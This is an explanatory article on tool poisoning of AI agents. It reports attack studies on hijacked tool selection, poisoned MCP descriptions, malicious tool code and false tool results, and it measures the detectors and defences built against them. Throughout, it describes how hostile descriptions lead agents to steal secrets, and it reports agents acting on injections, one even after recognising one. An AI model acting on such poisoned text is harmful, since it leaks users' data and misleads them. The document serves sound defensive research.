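These rates need a different baseline from ToolTweak's. The agent usually had two suitable tools, the honest one and the copy, so an even split would give the attacker 50%. Dai and colleagues don't report how often the agent would choose a tool with an exact copy of the honest description. When a stripped-down version of their method only rephrased the text, the agent chose the malicious tool 40% of the time. The stronger evidence comes from a test with three suitable honest tools and one malicious one, where the agent chose the malicious tool 75.9% of the time, compared with 25% under an even split.

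### Why a search for commands finds nothing

Many defences against prompt injection, including the training methods SecAlign and StruQ, assume that the attacker's text contains an instruction that competes with the user's. When Shi and colleagues ran ToolHijacker against models trained with these methods, the models still selected the attacker's tool for between 87% and 99.7% of requests. The models were following the user's instruction to pick the best tool for the task, but the attack had corrupted the evidence they used to choose.

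Known-answer detection fails for a similar reason. The checker asks a model to repeat a phrase and ignore the text that follows. If the model does something else, the text probably contains an injected command. A description of a weather tool doesn't distract the model from repeating the phrase, so this check missed all of Shi and colleagues' malicious documents.

A detector sensitive enough to react to tool descriptions can produce false alarms. When Dai and colleagues tried PromptLocate, a recent detector of injected instructions, it flagged every honest description as malicious, because honest documentation also reads like instructions.

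Other filters measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled or unnatural text scores high. On MetaTool, Shi and colleagues' best perplexity filter caught one of seven malicious documents when a language model had written the persuasive part, and three of seven when the method had altered individual words. Sneh and colleagues found that ToolTweak's descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the originals, so a stricter filter would start to reject clumsy descriptions by honest developers. But ToolTweak's descriptions were also much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well.

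A language model asked to judge the text can detect cruder versions of the attack. In Dai and colleagues' tests, such a judge flagged 85% of ToolHijacker's descriptions on TSABench but none of Dai and colleagues' own. Four detectors built for MCP flagged at most 6.4% of Dai and colleagues' descriptions on either single-request tool set. The 85% result is also relevant to a disagreement about whether ToolHijacker's descriptions contain obvious instructions. Shi and colleagues say they don't, but Dai and colleagues found phrases in ToolHijacker's output telling the model always to choose the tool. Dai and colleagues generated that output themselves, so the two groups may have examined different text.

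People did no better than the detectors at spotting the new attack. Twenty participants ranked sets of six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The average rank was 4.03 for honest descriptions, 4.00 for Dai and colleagues' malicious ones, and 2.68 for ToolHijacker's. With only twenty sets, the study could have missed a small difference.

### Marketing or attack

Honest developers also want agents to choose their tools. The functional half of a ToolHijacker description explains what the tool does in terms users are likely to use, as good documentation should. Praise is harder to classify, because a tool might be reliable and its developer might believe it is the best. An honest company and an attacker could write the same sentence, so it's impossible to tell from the text alone which of them did.

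*From Docs to Descriptions*, a 2026 paper on the quality of MCP server descriptions, notes that these descriptions are typically short and varied and that there is no established standard for them.

Companies that run tool directories restrict the wording of tool names and descriptions, which avoids having to judge intent. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit promotional or comparative tool names, such as "pick_me", "best" and "official". Descriptions may not favour or disparage other plugins, encourage the model to choose the plugin's own tools over theirs, or recommend using a tool more broadly than its purpose warrants. Anthropic's directory policy (2026) requires narrow, unambiguous descriptions that match what the tool does, and forbids interference with Claude's calls to other tools.

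I think this is the right approach, because an honest developer loses only a few adjectives and a reviewer doesn't have to guess at motives. But OpenAI's rules also restrict some legitimate designs. A tool may not tell the model to call another company's plugin to complete its work, so a booking tool that depends on someone else's customer lookup would have to build in its own.

Enforcement is the weaker part. Anthropic automatically scans each submitted server and lists it as a "Community" connector by default. Reviewers test each tool only if the server moves up to a higher tier. An automatic scan can easily reject a tool named "best", but Dai and colleagues' descriptions show that an attacker can gain an advantage by writing very little.

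### From winning selection to doing harm

If the preferred tool works properly, the user may lose nothing, but competing developers lose business even if their tools are just as good, and lose income if they charge per call. Sneh and colleagues compare this to search engine optimisation, in which websites compete for a high place in search results.

A malicious tool gains more from selection because it receives the arguments the model sends. For a document converter, that could be a confidential file. The success rates for ToolHijacker, ToolTweak and *Spoofing the Toolbox* measure how often tools were selected, not how often data was stolen. Dai and colleagues, for instance, wrote descriptions but built no harmful tools.

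The probability that a malicious tool causes harm is the probability that the model selects it, multiplied by the probability that harm follows after selection. The second probability may be close to 1 if the tool's own code does the damage, but it is lower if the attacker also needs the model to fill in an argument wrongly. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) studies this combined attack, in which one description leads the agent to choose the attacker's tool over suitable alternatives and then call it with a value the attacker picked.

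The same paper notes that service providers typically limit the length of tool descriptions, which can make attacks harder. The success rate of CTH, an earlier attack, fell from 81.2% to 31% when its descriptions had to be short. A length limit would do less against ToolHijacker because its descriptions were already about as long as those of legitimate tools.

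## How often current models act on poisoned documentation

Invariant Labs did not measure how often attacks like its poisoned calculator succeed. Wang, Gao and colleagues made the first large measurement in *MCPTox* (August 2025). They took 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models, checking each case by hand. Each case paired a harmless request with one poisoned tool. They put the poisoned tool's description in the model's system prompt beside the server's legitimate tools, sent the request and recorded which tools the model tried to call. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the poisoned description's instructions.

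Across 20 model settings, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. Qwen3-14b without reasoning had the lowest, 5.1%.

Attacks that only changed an argument, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, 46.7% of the time. Attacks in which a background rule added a separate harmful call succeeded 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for a model to detect because the call is still the one the user wanted.

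Forceful wording made little difference on average. Marking the hostile text as important raised the attack success rate by 2.0 percentage points, and telling the model to ignore earlier instructions raised it by 2.6. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, marking the text as important lowered the success rate of the changed-argument attacks from 47.7% to 6.4%.

Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the hostile text. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool directly.

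Wang and colleagues also took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides them in the data a tool returns, and moved them into tool descriptions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8b acted on 0.1% of these, compared with 41.8% of the MCPTox attacks. A tool's result is the most recent text the model has read, while a description is one of many and has to specify when the model should act on it. Success rates for one kind of injection therefore don't reliably predict those for the other.

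### Counting calls, contacts and thefts

MCPTox recorded the calls models chose to make. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the tools, in tests from 22 to 24 July 2026. Each agent had access to an honest MCP server, with five tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious one with poisoned tools. A shared folder contained a planted secret. The attacker's address belonged to the researchers' own web server, which logged every request. The researchers gave each agent a harmless task, then checked its tool calls and the web server's log.

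Their grid had 12 set-ups (11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface), 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, which makes 9,720 combinations. Of these, 237 ended in errors and the researchers skipped 268, mostly because four frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. That left 2,113 successful attacks and 7,102 failed ones:

2,113 / (2,113 + 7,102) = 2,113 / 9,215 = 22.9%

The successes differ in how far the attack got.

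| Strongest evidence of harm | Cases | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The planted secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% |
| A request reached the server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent issued a hostile call, but no request reached the server | 1,371 | 64.9% |

Most of the last row consists of the 1,067 calls to dummy tools, which could have become thefts if the tools had worked. In another 290 cases the agent read the secret file but did not send it, and the remaining 14 involved a tool that the scenario had forbidden.

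Errors make little difference to the overall rate, which would be 22.4% if they were all counted as failed attacks and 24.9% if they were all counted as successes. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the whole grid twice, and the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points. But the verdict changed for about one combination in fifteen, so rates based on a handful of successes are less certain.

### Differences between models

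The choice of model mattered far more than anything else in the study.

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
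| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 | 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 | 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 | 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

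Claude Fable 5 has fewer valid tests than most models because the provider's content filter often stopped the request before the model produced anything, and Shaikh and Montaruli counted this as an error. A blocked request leaks nothing, though it also leaves the user's task undone, so 0.4% is a reasonable attack success rate for the model together with its filter. The rate would rise to 13.5% if every error were counted as a successful attack. Nobody knows what the model would have done in those cases without the filter.

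Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its valid tests (about 42%), citing the poisoned description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusal rate in MCPTox was below 3%, so explicit refusal seems to have become much more common, at least among Claude models and on these attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted 453 attacks but explicitly refused only 17 of them.

In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the hostile call. The most susceptible models, including Amazon Nova Pro, showed no sign of detecting the attacks.

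The low rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, at 70.9%, but its rate here was 3.6%, possibly because it made few tool calls of any kind in these frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli did not test whether the models could complete the tasks without an attack, so a model that handles tools badly would look the same as one that resists the attack.

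Success rates also varied by type of attack. Attacks in the "tool poisoning" class, which covers 26 of the 45 scenarios, succeeded 27.2% of the time. Within that class, descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66.0% of the time. Hiding the instructions in invisible characters never worked in 209 tests. But many of the smaller classes contain only one scenario, so their rates may depend more on the particular text used than on the type of attack.

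### Frameworks that protect by accident

Shaikh and Montaruli ran every model in different frameworks to find out whether the software around a model adds any protection. In nine of the twelve set-ups, the success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%. A chi-squared test, which compares the differences between groups with what chance alone might produce, gave p = 0.91, so these nine are statistically indistinguishable. (The test assumes independent observations. Every framework ran the same models and scenarios, so Shaikh and Montaruli treat the result only as a description.)

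Although the averages are similar, individual models' success rates varied across the same nine set-ups, by 36.5 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 10.2 for the median model. The framework may therefore still matter to a company that has already chosen its model.

Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it doesn't allow two tools with the same name. The malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name in 14 scenarios, and in those the poisoned description never reached the model. An attacker could get around this by picking another name.

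AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and none of its requests reached the attacker's server. The models still produced hostile calls, but AG2's software for running tools rarely completed the outgoing ones. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore warn against treating AG2 as a hardened framework. The missing test without attacks would also have shown whether AG2 completes the outgoing calls that users want.

At the other end of the range, smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, with the descriptions as comments. Shaikh and Montaruli think this bypasses safety training that used the more common structured format.

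The test design may have made the frameworks look more alike than they are. Five of them, including LangChain and smolagents, could not handle duplicate tool names when the researchers connected both servers, so the researchers merged the two tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version of any duplicate. Without this step, some of these frameworks would have failed or dropped one of the tools, which might have given them some of Pydantic AI's accidental protection.

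### A scanner for poisoned descriptions

None of the frameworks checks what a description contains, so Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to test such a check. When a server registers its tools, the scanner looks for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and wording typical of instructions. They ran it on the 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten MCP servers.

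| Check | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| Length over 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

All of the scanner's correct detections came from the check for instruction wording, and the other two checks added only false alarms. Some of the 25 scenarios that the scanner missed put their instructions outside the description, which is the only part it scans. The others used wording or characters that its patterns did not cover.

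At this rate, the scanner would raise about seven false alarms in an application with 100 harmless tools. Six of the nine harmless descriptions it flagged merely named another tool from the same server, for example to recommend it for a different kind of file. A stricter rule against mentioning other tools would catch more attacks but would also reject useful documentation more often.

The scanner needs very few resources to run and would stop the crudest attacks before they reached a susceptible model. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend also checking for changed descriptions and validating tool results.

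### Whether more capable models are easier to poison

Wang and colleagues concluded from MCPTox that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their evidence comes mainly from the Qwen3 family, which they tested in four sizes with reasoning on and off.

| Qwen3 model | Success rate, reasoning on | Success rate, reasoning off |
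|---|---|---|
| 8b | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| 14b | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| 32b | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| 235b | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate at every model size, by between 22 and 35 percentage points. The effect of size is much less clear. Wang and colleagues report that vulnerability fell from the 8b model to the 14b, rose above the 8b's level at 32b, and fell again at 235b.

In Shaikh and Montaruli's results, the newer Claude models, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, all had rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. This is evidence against a concern they repeat, that better instruction following may make models more susceptible. The Mistral results fit that concern better. Mistral Large 3 had a rate of 43.7%, about double the 21.6% of its predecessor, Mistral Large 2, and higher than the 34.3% of the much smaller Ministral 3 14B.

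Studies of other kinds of prompt injection are just as mixed on whether larger models are easier to attack. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tests hostile text meant to influence how a model ranks documents. Larger Gemma-3 models were mostly more susceptible, but the Qwen-3 models showed no consistent pattern, and in one setting the smallest was the easiest to attack. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 47.0% for Qwen-2.5 7B and 42.5% for the 14B version, though the larger model ran in a compressed form.

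Two larger comparisons used scores on general ability tests instead of model size. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models' attack success rates with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, on a scale where −1 would mean that more capable models were always less vulnerable and 0 would mean no linear relationship. With so few models, this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.28 across 19 models, using a test of academic knowledge. Squaring these correlations shows that test scores account for less than a tenth of the variation between models in either study.

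The effect of reasoning may depend on the model or on the attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. Their attacks were in tool results and files, whereas those in MCPTox were in tool descriptions.

A model needs some ability for an attack to work, because if it can't follow conditional instructions, it won't follow a hostile instruction of that kind either. But when a weak model rarely acts on an attack, the reason may instead be that the attack text didn't suit it. GPT-3.5-turbo acted on 1.2% of MCPTox's ordinary implicit attacks, but on 84.2% of those written by Li and colleagues' automated procedure.

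Greater capability therefore doesn't always make a model more susceptible. Shaikh and Montaruli think each provider's safety training explains the differences better than a model's size or age. This fits the gap between the Claude and Mistral families, but they inferred it from the results because they could not examine how any provider had trained its models.

### Attackers who can revise their text

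The 45 scenarios use techniques that other researchers had already published, and every model received the same text. A developer may have trained its model on similar examples, which could partly explain a low rate. Each test consisted of a single user request, and the study measured only data theft, although a poisoned description might also lead an agent to delete or alter files. The study also omits newer models such as Claude Opus 5, whose *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 24 July, the last day of the tests.

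An adaptive attacker watches how the model responds and rewrites the text until an attack works. Dziemian and colleagues describe a large public competition for such attackers, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to meet its scenario's criteria, which normally required the agent to perform a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final answer.

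Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were more vulnerable (4.82%) than agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.13%) or wrote code (2.51%). These rates are low compared with those from MCPTox, but their denominator includes every participant's failed experiments. At least one attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

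Attacks that succeeded against the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, often worked on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 of these attacks, and between 44% and 81% of them succeeded against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5.

The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, so real attackers would usually find the task harder. But the participants could not edit tool descriptions, and placed their text in things like emails and files. The competition has continued, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six new rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

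Developers also use Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, to test models before release. In a coding environment, it succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, according to VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation. Additional safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. Shaikh and Montaruli's rate for the same model was 1.5%. The two tests put the hostile text in different places, so Shade's adaptive attacks may not account for the whole difference.

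Anthropic has published results for several newer models on another prompt injection benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces some of these results.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
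| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic has an interest in these results, but Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 rank in the same order here as in Shaikh and Montaruli's independent test. Repeated attempts make an attack clearly more likely to succeed, even against the strongest models. An attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 rises from 0.2% on one attempt to 2% within 15.

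*A2M* (2026) comes closer to tool poisoning, because the attacker can rewrite both a tool's documentation and the results it returns. The attacker first analyses records of what the agent did, then uses that analysis to improve the text so that the agent calls the malicious tool and then does what the attacker wants. Agents using GLM-4.6 called the malicious tool 93.6% of the time on average, and the attacker achieved the harmful goal 74.4% of the time.

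When the researchers used the same text on four other models without adapting it, the two averages fell to 63.6% and 24.5%. An attacker who can't observe the target agent would therefore do much worse, at least with this method. But many agents run on models that anyone can pay to use, so an attacker could often practise on the same model before publishing the tool.

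## Malicious code and false results from tools

A tool can have an accurate description and do its advertised job while its code also harms the user. Suppose someone installs a tool that converts documents to PDF. Its description explains this and gives the model no other instructions. When the agent calls the tool, the code returns a correct PDF, but it also searches the user's computer for stored passwords and sends them to the attacker.

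*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious code in agents' tools, explains that a tool running on the user's computer inherits most of the agent's permissions. The tool normally receives the user's request and the agent's earlier steps only if the agent passes them as arguments, but it can read and change the same files as the agent. These often include the agent's memory (notes it keeps between tasks), its knowledge base (documents it consults) and the user's credentials, which developers commonly keep in a plain text file named `.env`. A remote tool runs on its operator's server, so it receives only what the agent sends.

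In this attack, the model sees no suspicious text. The documentation is accurate, the call is the one the user wanted, and the result is correct. Training a model to resist injected instructions doesn't help, because the attack contains none, and an approval window would show an ordinary request to convert a document. Most of the defences described so far examine text, and TRUSTDESC assumes the code is harmless.

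Attackers already publish malicious tools. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 real skills that claim a harmless purpose but contain a hidden function. Some search the user's files for keys and credentials and send them to the attacker. Others install malware, which runs with the permissions of whoever installed the skill.

### What malicious code can damage

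Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviours and sort them by three properties that security engineers try to protect.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read private data. The PDF converter violates it by copying the user's passwords.

A malicious tool can violate integrity, the requirement that nobody alters data or code without permission, by inserting false records into the agent's memory or knowledge base. These records may lead the agent to give wrong answers in later tasks, and they can remain after the user removes the tool.

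Availability means that a system works when its user needs it. A tool can violate this just by replying very slowly, since the agent waits for the result.

These categories overlap in practice. Hu and colleagues classify deleting a credentials file as an integrity violation and encrypting it as an availability violation, though both lock the user out.

The four commercial coding models that Hu and colleagues tried produced such tools at an average cost of 1.3 to 3.3 cents each.

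### How well scanners detect malicious code

Hu and colleagues tested scanners on three collections of tools. The first contains 1,300 standalone malicious tools, which have no useful function. The second contains 5,727 real tools from public directories that the researchers modified by adding harmful code. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all of them still worked as advertised while also causing the harm. The third contains 4,846 real tools that the researchers left unchanged and treated as benign.

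VirusTotal checks a file with many antivirus programs, and the researchers counted an alarm from any of them as an alarm from VirusTotal. Bandit and Semgrep search code for risky or suspicious patterns. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, Cisco's MCP Scanner and Ant Group's MCPScan use a language model to examine a tool's code and description. A combined scanner raises an alarm if any of these six does.

The table pools the rates that Hu and colleagues report for each behaviour and each category of tool. They counted false alarms by repository, the folder in which a developer publishes code. The 4,846 benign tools came from 1,147 repositories.

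| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools caught | Altered real tools caught | Benign repositories flagged | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 30.7% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% | 75.2% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% | 42.2% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 41% | 37% | 38% | 41.1% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 1% | 44.7% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% | 37.5% |
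| Combined | 74% | 92% | 66% | 81.4% |

VirusTotal caught none of the standalone tools and only four of the 1,300 altered tools that the researchers submitted to it. Antivirus programs are best at recognising malware that someone has already reported, and these tools were new. The results of *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test of scanners for skills, fit this explanation. VirusTotal was among the best scanners on malicious skills that others had already found in public registries, but among the worst on the full test set, which consisted mostly of new ones. The share it caught differed by 66 percentage points between the two sets.

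AI-Infra-Guard flagged about 38% of both the malicious tools and the benign repositories, so its alarms were almost no help in identifying malicious tools. MCPScan flagged benign repositories slightly more often than malicious tools.

The combined scanner was 81.4% accurate, but a scanner that flagged everything would have scored about 86%, because about 86% of the test items were malicious. The combined scanner also wrongly flagged more than half of the benign repositories in every category, from 51% in the miscellaneous group to 82% for cloud storage (which had only 17 repositories).

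These false alarms also make the results on altered tools look better than they are. Hu and colleagues point out that many of the real tools would have triggered an alarm before anyone added harmful code. On standalone tools, where this doesn't apply, the combined scanner caught every tool that misused credentials, but missed 76% of those that encrypted files and 85% of those that took over the computer's graphics processor. Encryption and heavy computation are also common in legitimate software, which may be why the scanners missed so many of these tools.

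Two of the researchers checked whether some of the "benign" tools were malicious, which would have inflated the measured false alarm rate. They read the code of 200 randomly chosen tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious. A few malicious tools could remain undiscovered, but far too few to explain why the scanner flagged two thirds of the repositories.

### Why most alarms would be false

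Most of the tools in the test were malicious, but malicious tools are probably a small share of any real directory. Suppose a directory runs the combined scanner on 10,000 tools, of which 1% are malicious. In the test, the scanner caught about 89% of the tools in the two malicious collections. It also flagged about 66% of benign repositories, and this example assumes the same rate for individual benign tools.

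| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the directory | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 89 | 6,534 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 3,366 |

The scanner raises 6,623 alarms, of which 89 are correct. As a formula, the probability that a flagged tool is malicious is

P(malicious | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.89) / (0.01 × 0.89 + 0.99 × 0.66) ≈ 0.013

About 98.7% of the alarms are false, so reviewers would have to examine 74 flagged tools, on average, to find a malicious one. The false-alarm rate per tool may be lower than 66%, because a repository holds about four tools on average and a problem in any part of it can set off the alarm. But even at a rate of 20%, about 96% of the alarms would be false.

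Cisco's scanner would do much better in this directory, although its accuracy in the test was only 44.7%. It caught about 36% of the malicious tools and flagged 0.6% of the benign repositories, so it would raise about 95 alarms, 36 of them correct. A small team could check them all. But the scanner would miss 64 malicious tools, including nearly all of those that exhaust the computer's resources.

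The 1% figure is an assumption, and published counts give rates above and below it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. The security company Snyk found 76 among 3,984 in one registry, or 1.9%, according to Guo and colleagues. About one in 460 of the combined scanner's alarms would be correct at the lower rate, and about one in 39 at the higher. Both counts include only skills confirmed as malicious, so the true shares may be larger.

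Newer scanners designed for skills have the same problem. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner (a different product from its MCP Scanner) caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. Adding a small language model did not remove the false alarms. The best skill scanner in Guo and colleagues' test caught 98.4% of skills with malicious code, but did far worse when the harm was in the written instructions. They also tested general scanners for software packages and prompt injection, one of which flagged 3,979 of 4,000 popular benign skills.

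Hu and colleagues suggest that a scanner should compare what a tool claims to do with what its code does. A backup tool has a reason to upload files and a calculator doesn't, so the comparison could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. They did not test the idea, and like TRUSTDESC, it requires the source code.

### False answers

A tool can also do harm by returning false information, even if it never touches the user's files. Qin and colleagues give the example of a corrupted news service. The returned text may contain hostile instructions, as in the prompt injection attacks described earlier, but a false statement alone can do harm.

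Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents pass on false results. They gave 14 models a web search tool, another model that summarised documents, and a tool that ran code for arithmetic. They altered the answer in each tool's result. In the main test, the false answer was plausible, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one.

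| Tool | Agent gave the false answer | Agent gave it on questions it could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the better measure of misplaced trust, since people use a search tool to find information the model lacks. All 14 models initially answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results. Each question had one fixed false answer, so a second search would tend to confirm the first.

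Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. All four gave the false answer about half the time. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, poisoned tool descriptions succeeded against these two Claude models less than 2% of the time. The two studies measured very different things, but together they suggest that a model can be good at refusing instructions from untrusted sources and still believe false information from them.

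When two Qwen models gave a false arithmetic answer, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and it usually contained the correct number too. But across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false result included a warning, or 1.5% when Meta's Muse Glimmer is excluded.

Six models also received the same false arithmetic results in the user's message instead of from a tool. They repeated the false number 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% when it came from the tool. The set-ups differed in other ways, such as whether the model could run code itself, so the label "tool result" may not explain the whole gap.

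Instructing these six models to verify conflicting results reduced their rate of false answers from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for arithmetic, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools returned correct results. Training the models further on examples of false results brought only small gains and sometimes made the models worse.

Tools also return bad data by accident. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduced faults into the tools of four agents. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. A separate monitor that checked the tools' outputs and prompted the agent to correct problems reduced the average rate from 17.3% to 10.8%. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that an agent that keeps receiving misleading results can do worse than one that gets no tool results.

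### Tools that behave well until the final call

An agent can test an unfamiliar tool with a few harmless calls before relying on it. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines malicious tools designed to pass such a test. The tool gives plausible results at first and turns harmful only when a later call meets a hidden condition, which requires certain settings to be present and certain safety settings to be missing. Yan and colleagues call this cognitive poisoning, because the early results lead the agent to trust the tool.

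TRUST-BENCH is a benchmark built from 1,753 tasks in five existing collections. Each malicious case is paired with a safe control that has the same task and the same outward tool, but whose final call keeps the review or safety step that the malicious case omits. A defence therefore can't do well just by recognising dangerous-sounding tasks or by rejecting everything. Two people checked each pair. On the first pass, they rejected 164 pairs outright and disagreed on another 93. The researchers repaired or dropped the faulty pairs, and the final benchmark has 1,970 cases.

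In each case, the agent probes the tool three times. It asks for a normal response, checks that identifiers and checksums (short codes that change when a file's contents change) are consistent, and runs a test in a sandbox. The defence then sees the results and a proposed final call, which it must accept or reject.

Yan and colleagues' own defence, VISTA-Guard, counts the mismatches, changed identifiers and warnings in the probe results. It passes these counts and a summary of the final call's settings to a language model that the researchers trained to rate the risk. In one case, two of the three probes of a document editor returned a changed checksum. The final call would have exported a shared document with change tracking off, though it also contained reassuring settings such as `safe_mode=true`. A general language model used as a judge accepted the call, but VISTA-Guard rejected it.

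To compare defences, Yan and colleagues use a score called GuardedJoint:

G = max(0, 100 − 2A − 1.5R)

Here A is the percentage of malicious calls that the defence accepts, and R is the percentage of harmless calls that it rejects. A defence scores 0 if it accepts every call or if it rejects every call.

| Defence | Malicious calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected | GuardedJoint |
|---|---|---|---|
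| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard with Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 11.6% | 67.6 |
| VISTA-Guard with CWM-32B | 5.2% | 40.4% | 39.0 |
| Simple word-based classifier, same input | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, full record | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% | 0 |
| ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing defences | 100% | 0% | 0 |

VISTA-Guard had an advantage over GPT-5.4, ToolShield and GuardAgent because the researchers trained it, but not them, on cases from the same benchmark. The word-based classifier also had this training, and it beat one of the six versions of VISTA-Guard. The best version's score ranged from 60.8 to 100 across parts of the benchmark.

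On 9,216 cases with unfamiliar kinds of tools, VISTA-Guard accepted 2.4% of malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of harmless ones, for a score of 56.9. The word-based classifier scored 50.3. ToolShield scored 43.3 after accepting every malicious call in the main test, so these cases probably contained more obvious signs of danger. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this second test is simpler than the problem they set out to study.

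The base-rate problem applies here too. If 1% of final calls were malicious, the best version of VISTA-Guard would block about 96 malicious calls and 495 harmless ones out of every 10,000. With unfamiliar tools, it would block about 2,500 harmless ones.

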